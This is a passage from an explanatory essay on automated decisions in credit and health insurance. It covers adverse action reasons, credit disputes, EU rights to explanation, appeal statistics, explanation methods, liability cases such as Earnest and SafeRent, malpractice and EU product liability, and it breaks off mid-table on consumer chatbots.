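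UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), to produce records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines its care coordinators and medical directors. The company does not have to disclose the tool's source code, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, but the personnel records are more relevant to whether the tool decides coverage.

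People can feel pressure to agree with a machine even when nobody formally grades them. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse who objected when an AI alert led to a treatment order that was wrong for a patient with damaged kidneys. Colleagues took the objection as defiance, although nobody was acting in bad faith.

Software can also grade how doctors reason. NYU Langone Health has used machine learning since 2021 to grade doctors' notes, and its *Artificial intelligence feedback physician notes improves patient care* reports that the feedback improved the notes. Schaye and colleagues (2025) developed similar assessments of the clinical reasoning in trainee doctors' admission notes at two institutions. Such grading is a form of process accountability, and it doesn't require doctors to reach the same diagnosis as a machine. Doctors may still learn to write what the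 software rewards, much as borrowers learn to do what raises their credit scores.

### When a grade is worth having

A grade helps an employer or regulator hold a professional to account if it can separate careless decisions from unlucky ones and from justified disagreements with the machine. The correct answers therefore have to come from a source other than the professional or the machine, such as a loan's repayment record, a later diagnosis, or specialists who read the case without knowing what either had decided. The employer also has to assign cases itself, or at least count the people who were turned away. A grade based on fifty cases may justify talking to a doctor about their decisions, but it isn't enough to justify dismissing them.

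When results are rare or slow to arrive, reviewing how someone decided is fairer than judging them by results. A bank can check whether a loan officer opened the file, looked at evidence outside the score and recorded a reason. This works only if an officer who disagrees with the scorecard can still pass the review.

The employer also needs to look for mistakes both when staff override the score and when they follow it. A bank that audits only overrides will miss the officer who wrongly followed the score, such as the one who confirmed the refusal of the applicant with the missing credit limit.

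## Whether the person affected can get reasons and a correction

When a bank or insurer refuses someone, that person may have the only evidence that the decision was wrong. To get it changed, they have to learn why they were refused and find someone who will look at their evidence.

### What a refused borrower learns

Suppose the applicant with the missing credit limit lives in the United States. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either give the reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low.

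If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report, according to Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice*.

An applicant's rights also depend on how the lender got a record, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), which gives the example of rent history. If a screening company supplied the history, the applicant can get a copy and dispute it. If the landlord supplied it directly, the applicant can usually only ask what kind of information the landlord gave.

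### How a score becomes a reason

Lenders usually choose reasons from a standard list of codes. For a points-based scorecard, the official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Another common method measures the shortfall from the maximum points for each factor.

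These methods can give different answers. The self-employed applicant in the earlier example scored 531.9, below the threshold of 540. The comparison figures here are invented:

| | Debt ratio | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 271.0 | 260.9 |
| Average among people who only just passed | 268.0 | 274.0 |
| Shortfall from that average | None | 13.1 |
| Highest possible points | 290.0 | 276.5 |
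| Shortfall from the highest | 19.0 | 15.6 |

The first method gives employment as the main reason, and the second gives the debt ratio. Both describe the scorecard accurately, but the first might lead the applicant to look for a salaried job and the second to pay off debt.

The commentary requires lenders to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant won't understand how it relates to repayment. Lenders don't have to explain how or why that reason counted against the applicant.

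The applicant with the missing limit would get a reason such as "balances too high compared to credit limits". This matches what the scorecard calculated, but it is false about the applicant, who may take it as advice to pay off the card. Only someone who already knows that they use little of their credit is likely to suspect an error in the file.

### Correcting the file does not reopen the loan

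An applicant who suspects an error can dispute it with the bureau, which usually has 30 days to investigate. The bureau passes the dispute to the card issuer, which checks its own records and replies. If those records are also wrong, the issuer may confirm the error. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission followed up with 121 people from its credit file study who had unresolved disputes, and 84 of them still believed at least one item was wrong.

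People can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), but Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that complaints rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. The CFPB blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for misusing the system, and it is changing the portal. If the changes make complaining harder, people with genuine errors could fail to get them corrected.

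A successful dispute only corrects the credit file. Federal law doesn't require the lender to score the old application again, so the applicant has to reapply.

Colorado will give applicants more help from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions about customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and provide a way to correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). An applicant who could see that the credit limit was missing from the data would not have to infer the error from a reason code.

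### Which federal rules remain

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew much of its guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists three documents about giving reasons and handling disputes. In a 2022 circular, the agency had told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific, accurate reasons. In a later one, it warned them not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if that reason did not describe what they had actually considered. The third document covered how credit bureaus and lenders should investigate disputes.

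The withdrawal didn't change the law those documents interpreted. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Federal Agency Interpretation*, points out that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once without questioning the content of any of them. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and under its commentary those reasons must still accurately describe the factors the lender scored. But lenders that use complex models no longer have a current CFPB statement on how the agency would apply those rules.

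The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* lists three main changes, none concerning adverse action notices. One removes "disparate impact", the idea that a neutral rule can be discriminatory because it harms one group much more than another. An applicant may therefore still learn from a notice which factor counted against them, but have a weaker argument that using it was unlawful. The law firm says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

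Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, argues that the AI framework from the OCC, a US bank supervisor, ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### The European right to challenge a score

The European Union's rules cover automated decisions in general, not only loans. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the source of the right that Huq questions, applies to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest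 the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) dealt with who owes those duties when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not disclose how much weight it gave each factor, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, and the lender might not have known how the score worked.

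Under the ruling, applicants may need to show how heavily the lender relied on the score, but the evidence is in the lender's records.

The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22) concerned what the explanation must contain. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts how a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result.

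The company also can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This partly answers Bednarz and Przhedetsky, who argue that trade secrecy prevents people from challenging credit models.

Since 20 November 2026, a new EU consumer credit directive has also let borrowers request a clear explanation, human intervention, and a review of both the credit assessment and the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the directive's right to an explanation displaces the more general one in Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

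Article 22 may change. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission's draft would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package in October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

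The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make significant automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. The Act's data protection provisions are all in force, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *What goes into an explanation?*. A British borrower who is refused credit can therefore still challenge an automated decision, but has less power to object to the use of automation.

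### A patient whose insurer refuses to pay

US patients have more ways to formally challenge a decision than borrowers do. Most private health plans must explain a denial in writing and let the patient appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. If the plan still refuses on medical grounds, the patient can usually ask for an outside review that binds the insurer. A Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its own denial of care must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer.

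Short deadlines can keep people from using these rights, especially in a nursing home. When a Medicare Advantage plan decides to stop paying, the patient may get only two days' notice and has to request a fast appeal by noon on the day before coverage ends. A patient who misses that deadline has slower options, but may have to pay for care or leave while waiting. In a 2023 survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation, most insured adults were unaware or unsure of their legal right to appeal.

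KFF's analyses of 2023 data, both published in January 2025, show how rarely patients appeal:

| | Medicare Advantage, requests for approval before care | HealthCare.gov plans, claims from in-network providers |
|---|---|---|
| Share denied | 6.4% | 19% |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.7% | Less than 1% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded at least partly | 81.7% | 44% |

Out of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, patients or their doctors appeal 117 and win about 96, or 82% of the appeals. The share of all denials that are wrong may be different, because nobody learns how the other 883 would have fared on appeal. The appeal statistics are compatible with anywhere from 9.6% of denials being reversible, if all of those would have failed, to 97.9%, if all would have succeeded.

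This is much like the lender's problem of not knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. Doctors probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make appeals succeed more often than they would if every denial were appealed. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, since the doctor may have sent records that were missing the first time.

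A random sample gives a much better estimate of how often denials are wrong. For a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, experts examined 250 denials of requests for approval that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week in June 2019. About 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure is older and based on a stricter definition of error, but it shows how misleading the success rate of appeals can be. A 13% error rate is also serious, since it would mean more than 400,000 wrongly refused requests among the roughly 3.2 million denials in 2023.

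### Why explanations disagree

Reason codes are fairly easy to calculate for a scorecard because each fact has its own points. In more complex models, the effect of one fact can depend on another, so lenders often use a separate method to explain the score after the model produces it.

Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, or at 30% if the applicant has both a high card balance and a short credit history. A lender wants to know how much the high balance contributed to the risk of an applicant who has both. Adding a high balance to an applicant with neither problem doesn't change the risk. Removing it from this applicant lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. SHAP, a popular method, averages a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added, so it attributes 10 points to the balance. All three are correct answers to different questions.

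A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval, has the same problem. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant either that a lower balance would have been enough or that a longer history would have been. A lender that wanted to hide an embarrassing factor could choose the explanation that left it out.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that explanations can also be unstable, since small changes in a case can produce different ones. It proposes giving users a card that states in plain language what they can and cannot conclude from an explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that, without strong assumptions about the model, people learn nothing new from common explanation methods about how it decides.

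### Explaining a decision and showing that it was wrong

Even a faithful explanation may not help someone challenge a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, changing your circumstances to get a better decision next time, from contesting a decision you believe was wrong. Most explanation methods serve recourse. For example, if an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, the model is probably wrong about somebody similar, but its decision about that applicant may still be right.

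They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- The lender used a wrong fact, such as a card balance in place of the missing credit limit.
- It ignored a fact that would have changed the decision, such as years of rent paid on time.
- Other models, with equally good evidence behind them, would have approved the applicant.

An applicant can provide the first two with a card statement or a landlord's reference. Only the lender or an auditor is likely to have the third, because it requires access to the training data. An applicant can rarely prove that they would have repaid. The self-employed applicant had a predicted default risk of 17.5%, so if the scorecard was well calibrated, more than four in five people like them would have repaid.

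Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data. They suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. A loan applicant whose credit limit was recorded incorrectly could enter the correct one and see whether the model would then approve the loan. This seems more useful than a better-worded reason, because it would show whether the error led to the refusal.

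### Decision models and missing records

Decision models such as Jev return an answer and a probability but no reasons. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, recommends that developers put all the relevant information into the question, since the model doesn't prompt for missing information. Rao contrasts Jev with models that write out their reasoning, but that reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced an answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues influenced language models' answers by always putting the correct option first in their examples, and this pattern didn't appear in the models' explanations.

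US law makes no exception for a lender that uses a decision model. The lender could derive reasons by changing one fact at a time, querying Jev again, and seeing how the probability changes. This would be inexpensive, but it would have the same problems as other explanations made after the fact, and Jev's answers can also depend on how the lender words the question.

To do this months later, the lender would need to know exactly what it asked the model and which version it used. Piernot and Jankov, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), warn that the organisation with the legal duty to explain often lacks this evidence. Its systems may record what went into an AI service and what came out, but not the model version, settings or thresholds. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host. A lender that couldn't reconstruct a refusal might instead explain what its current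 system would do, and the applicant would have no way to tell the difference.

Lenders could avoid much of this by keeping the input data, the exact question, the model version, the score and the threshold for every decision. They could also require suppliers to keep old model versions available, and the best time to insist on this is before signing the contract.

### Whether people need a reason or a remedy

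The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the best-known moral case for explanations in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her examples is a system Washington, D.C. used to evaluate teachers. Some lost their jobs partly because of its scores, which nobody could explain to them.

Vredenburgh argues that a right has to protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not be too burdensome. The interest she identifies is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their own interests to decision-makers and pursue their goals within the rules. People need to know the rules so that they can plan, and they need to be able to challenge mistakes and unfairness afterwards. This matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, and where those in charge have power and knowledge that others lack. Opaque decisions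 make self-advocacy very difficult, so Vredenburgh concludes that such institutions owe people explanations of the rules and their justification. She proposes that experts provide some of these explanations free of charge, which would help people who can't interpret a model themselves.

Critics doubt that explanations are the best way to protect this interest. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the reasons people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and prefers to judge those systems by their outcomes. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a general right. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm mostly want something done about the harm.

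About 5% of people in the Federal Trade Commission's study had credit file errors serious enough to affect the price of a loan, which suggests that such cases are not rare. These people could not learn which entry to dispute from an audit of average outcomes. They most need to see the data the lender used, which is much easier to provide than a full explanation of a complex model.

The critics are more convincing about what should happen after a refusal. A borrower who understands the refusal still needs the lender to score the application again. A patient can win an appeal without learning how an algorithm predicted the length of their stay, if an independent doctor reviews their condition in time. Insurers could also have the same independent reviewers check a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. This would help some patients who didn't know they could appeal and give a much better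 estimate of how often the insurer is wrong.

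## Who is liable when a scored decision does harm

A successful appeal or a corrected credit file does not compensate for the harm an error has already done. If the applicant with the missing credit limit borrowed $10,000 elsewhere for three years at 15% interest instead of 10%, the extra interest would come to about $860. A patient whose doctor misses a bleed in the brain may need care for life. Borrowers usually have to claim against the lender, while patients usually start with a claim against the clinician.

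### Why a lender answers for a model it bought

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors, the firms that take part in deciding whether to lend. An applicant who proves discrimination can recover actual losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and legal fees. A company that only sells the lender a score usually doesn't count as a creditor, and the lender can't escape liability by arguing that someone else built the model.

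Bank supervisors take the same position. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued with two other agencies in 2023, states that using an outside company does not diminish a bank's responsibility to obey the law. A bank can ask its supplier for an indemnity, a promise to cover the bank's losses. But the FDIC's *Third Party Risk*, a chapter for examiners, warns that an indemnity does not relieve the bank of its duties under fair lending law. The applicant and the regulator can still hold the bank to account, even if the supplier ends up paying.

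It is sensible for the bank to bear the cost, because it chose the model, set the threshold and earned the profit. The bank can also refuse to buy a model it isn't allowed to test, which no applicant can do. But a small bank may have little bargaining power over a large supplier. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a paper by bank trade groups, discusses making suppliers more accountable through the Bank Service Company Act, which lets supervisors examine some suppliers directly.

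Under housing law, people can sometimes sue the scoring company. Mary Louis sued SafeRent after she was turned down for a Massachusetts apartment. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge let the discrimination claim against the company continue. SafeRent later settled for about $2.3 million.

None of this helps the applicant whose card issuer left out the credit limit, because a mistake in a file isn't discrimination. The credit bureau owes damages only if its procedures were unreasonable. The card issuer has a duty to report accurately, but only government agencies can enforce it. The applicant can sue the issuer only if it fails to investigate properly after the bureau passes on a dispute. If the bureau's procedures were reasonable and the issuer corrects the file when asked, the applicant bears the $860.

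### The Earnest settlement

The best-known US enforcement case about AI in lending concerns Earnest, a student loan company. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Earnest's process had three stages and used "knockout rules" to reject some applicants early.

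One of those rules automatically rejected people because of their immigration status. The state also objected to the use of the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's borrowers default. An applicant could therefore lose points because other borrowers from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects.

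The state also alleged that Earnest trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and sent refused applicants inaccurate reasons. The National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* adds that staff could override the models without proper oversight. A lender can therefore become liable for its staff's changes to a model's decisions as well as for the model itself.

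Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and the immigration rule, write policies for its use of AI, and report regularly to the state. The settlement money goes to the state, and the announced terms include no compensation for the people Earnest refused. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The case also didn't test who is liable for a model bought from another company, since Earnest was accused of mishandling its own.

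States have continued to act against lenders, though not always over scores. VFCCU's *States Are Stepping Up*, a credit union company's blog post, describes a New Jersey case in which executives of a cash advance company were reportedly recorded telling staff to avoid certain racial and ethnic groups. Such a recording proves intent, which is much harder to show with a regression. New Jersey is also using lending patterns to look for discrimination by traditional lenders.

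### Unequal effects without intent

The state complained that the Cohort Default Rate had a disparate impact, which Regulation B accepted as a possible form of discrimination until July 2026. Under that rule, if the groups in the earlier example were defined by race, the lender that refused 15% of group A and 30% of group B would not have been liable for the gap alone. It could have answered that its model met a legitimate business need, such as predicting default, and would then have lost only if another method could meet that need equally well with a smaller gap.

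The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the agency has removed this test and that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that a neutral factor can still be unlawful if the lender deliberately chose or used it as a stand-in for race. That exception is hard to apply to machine learning, because a model trained to predict default can find a stand-in for race without anyone intending it.

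The change is one of several that followed a presidential order of April 2025 against disparate-impact liability. The current position depends on the type of loan:

- For mortgages and other home loans, people can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. The US housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on them in January 2026, and a further notice from HUD (2026) in August shows that the repeal was still only a proposal. It would leave the question to the courts and would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.
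- For car loans, credit cards and student loans, an applicant would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law.
- State law may provide a separate claim for any of these loans. NCLC lists Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey, California and Illinois among the states with strong statutes.

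Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, D.C., without asking the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the other on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Supporters of the rule reasonably complain about uncertainty. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), written by lawyers for the industry, says lenders could face scrutiny even when nobody had meant to discriminate. HUD makes a stronger argument, that fear of liability pushes organisations to adjust their results by race, which is itself discrimination. The Mortgage Bankers Association has made a similar argument in a lawsuit against New Jersey's disparate-impact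 rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The old test already allowed for much of this, because it permitted a gap that the lender could justify. In practice, it was useful mainly because it gave lenders a reason to look for an equally accurate, less unequal model. A lender that follows only the CFPB's reading has less reason to look, and may prefer not to know what it would find. If Earnest's case arose today, Massachusetts could still rely on its own consumer protection law, but an applicant in a state without such a law would have a much weaker claim.

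### One missed bleed

In a hypothetical case, a patient hits his head and has a CT scan. The hospital's software marks a possible bleed. The radiologist looks at the scan, decides the mark is a false alarm, and reports it as normal. The patient goes home, where the bleed grows and leaves him permanently disabled.

To win a malpractice claim in a US court, the patient has to prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, failed to meet the standard of care, and injured him as a result. The duty is rarely disputed. Researchers quoted in AJMC (2026) told mock jurors that the standard is the "care, skill, and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists" in the circumstances. Competent radiologists miss some bleeds, so a wrong reading alone isn't enough. The patient needs an expert to testify that an ordinary radiologist would have seen the bleed, or would have looked harder after the software's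 warning.

A patient who has proved everything else can still lose on causation. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients with a condition recover fully if treated promptly, and 50 do if treated late. Of the 50 left disabled after late treatment, 20 would have been disabled anyway, so the delay caused the disability in 30 of the 50 cases, or 60%. That meets the usual requirement of "more likely than not". If the recovery rates were 60 and 40 instead, the delay would account for only 20 of 60 disabilities, or 33%, and every one of those patients could lose. Some states avoid this by compensating patients for the lost chance of recovery. In the second example, they would typically award 20% of the full damages, because the delay cut the chance of recovery from 60% to 40%.

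A radiologist can look careless afterwards for either overruling the software or following it. Overruling a correct warning means ignoring evidence, and a radiologist who accepts a false all-clear can't usually defend the reading by saying that the software agreed. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that doctors were safest from liability if they provided the usual care whatever the software advised. Doctors who do this use the tool mainly to confirm what they already planned to do, and lose the benefit of its advice when it is better than their own judgment. The standard of care can also change if most radiologists come to rely on such software, and a radiologist who works without it may then have to justify that choice.

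The patient can also sue the hospital. A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, but many US radiologists are contractors, which makes such a claim harder. In many states, a hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it bought the software without testing it or knew that warnings were arriving late. The patient would need the hospital's records to prove this, and because many hospitals never test their models locally, those records may contain no test results.

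The developer is usually the hardest party to hold liable. In this case its software was right, so the patient has little basis for a claim against it. If the software had missed the bleed, he would have to show that it was defective, often by proving that a safer design was feasible. That would take access to the model and an expert who can analyse it. US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In addition, a developer can often meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor rather than the patient. Mello and Guha (2024), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, drew their lessons largely from 51 cases about software in general, because courts had decided few about AI.

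Contracts can shift the cost of a judgment to the hospital. Suppose a jury awards $2 million and holds the hospital and the developer equally responsible. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it pays the whole sum. If the contract instead limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of $100,000, the hospital can recover no more than that from the developer for a faulty product. Neither clause takes away the patient's right to sue the developer, since the patient never signed the contract. But both give the developer, which can repair the model, less reason to do so. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to use their bargaining power over these terms while developers are competing for their business.

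### What mock jurors made of a disagreement

The outcome of a lawsuit over the invented scan might depend on how jurors react to the software's warning. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *NEJM AI* by asking 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and judge whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the case (Medicine@Brown, 2025). One version did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the problem too or found it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

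AZmed's *AI Radiology Reduces Errors and Transparency Reduces Lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology software, gives these results:

| What participants read | Held the radiologist liable for the bleed | Held the radiologist liable for the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the 72.9% fell to 48.8%.

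Some of the harsher judgement is fair, because a radiologist who has been warned has more reason to look again. But jurors see only the cases in which the warning was right. If half of all warnings are false alarms, a radiologist who dismissed 100 warnings at random would be right in about 50 cases, and none of those 50 patients would have a reason to sue. Jurors can use the error rate to estimate how common such cases are.

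Liability also affects how radiologists are likely to behave. If the law punishes them more for dismissing a warning than for accepting one, they can protect themselves by accepting every warning, and half of the patients they send for more tests would have nothing wrong. The recruiting director described the same pressure to agree, though it came from a manager rather than the threat of a lawsuit.

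The participants were ordinary people who read a short summary, without hearing from opposing lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict how often radiologists would lose in court. The comparison between versions is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them.

The same team then tested whether a hospital could reduce the blame by changing how radiologists work. Some of the 282 participants read about a radiologist who had examined the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. According to AJMC, participants sided with the patient in that version about as often as when nobody had used AI. In Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein cautions that people's views of AI and liability are changing quickly. Examining each scan twice also takes longer,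 and lower blame doesn't show that patients received better care.

### The EU's new rules for defective software

The European Union has made it easier to bring claims against developers. Member states must put its revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised directive covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, except for free open-source software supplied outside a business.

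The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. Three changes matter most to a patient harmed by medical software:

- A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer then has to rebut it.
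- The manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

A manufacturer can't contract out of its liability to the patient, though it may be able to limit its liability to a hospital. It can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes that defence.

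Software can make a mistake without being defective, though. If it misses 5% of bleeds, as its maker stated, it may still provide all the safety that people are entitled to expect. A patient whose bleed was missed could then lose the case even with every document. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant who was wrongly refused a loan would have to use other laws, such as the GDPR, which allows compensation for harm caused by unlawful data processing.

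In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue anyone whose carelessness with AI had harmed them, including a bank or hospital that used it. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against hospitals and banks for careless use of AI therefore still depend on each country's rules about fault and proof.

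### Paying for errors that nobody could have prevented

Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would go further than the directive if it covered every harmful error rather than only defects. Its cost depends on which errors it covers. Suppose radiologists reading 100,000 scans without software miss 300 bleeds. Software helps them catch 120 of those, but its false all-clears lead them to miss 20 they would otherwise have caught, so the total falls to 200. If each missed bleed does $500,000 of harm, the software prevents $50 million of harm overall, or $500 per scan.

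If the developer had to pay for all 200 remaining misses, the bill would be $100 million, or $1,000 per scan, and hospitals would probably stop using software that saves patients from harm. If it had to pay only for the 20 misses the software caused, the bill would be $10 million, or $100 per scan, and the developer would still have a good reason to reduce false all-clears. Strict liability for harm the software causes can pay some victims and deter errors without removing a useful tool. Identifying those 20 patients among the 200 is difficult, but many of them could be identified if radiologists recorded their own opinions before seeing the software's results.

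Compulsory insurance covers damages that a developer owes but can't pay. It does not help a patient who can't establish liability. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended combining it with strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI, with a limit of €2 million for death or injury. Insurance can also deter errors if insurers charge more for worse systems, but they would need good records of past harm to set premiums, and there have been few claims. If they overestimated the risk, small developers might leave the market.

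A no-fault fund helps patients most. New Zealand has long paid people injured by medical treatment without requiring them to prove negligence, and in exchange they generally can't sue for compensation. The US has a fund for rare vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. In the example above, a levy of $100 per scan would pay for the 20 cases the software caused, excluding administrative costs. Patients would still have to show that a medical error, not the original illness, injured them.

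A fund could save a substantial amount on lawyers. Studdert and colleagues (2006) examined 1,452 closed US malpractice claims and found that for every dollar paid in compensation, another 54 cents went on administration, including legal costs. Claims took an average of five years to resolve. But a flat levy is a weak deterrent, because developers pay the same per scan however carefully they test. The fund could correct this by charging more for systems with worse results, or by paying the patient first and then recovering the money from a developer or hospital at fault.

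These proposals fit medicine better than lending, where each wrong refusal usually does less harm and no injury draws attention to it. A borrower owed $860 is unlikely to hire a lawyer, and many borrowers don't know they were wrongly refused. A regulator could instead require the lender to find everyone affected by the same fault, score them again and reimburse them for any extra cost they can document. Under such an order, the $2.5 million in the Earnest case could have gone to applicants.

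## Services that advise or decide for consumers directly

The applicant with the missing credit limit might ask a chatbot what to do about the refused loan. If the chatbot's advice is to pay off the card, the applicant could spend months doing so without ordering a credit report. No loan officer sees the conversation, and the advice gives the applicant no notice to dispute or decision to appeal. It is also hard to hold anyone else responsible for the advice, because the applicant chose to follow it.

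When a bank or hospital uses a score, an employee may check it, and the institution has duties to the person affected. Consumers who use a service directly have to check its advice themselves, usually with no training in the subject. How much protection they have depends on the kind of service.

| Service | Example of its use | What the provider owes the user in the US | Where a user can complain |
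|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Asking ChatGPT about a headache or a debt | Mainly what its terms promise and consumer protection law requires | The company, or a consumer agency that rarely settles individual cases |
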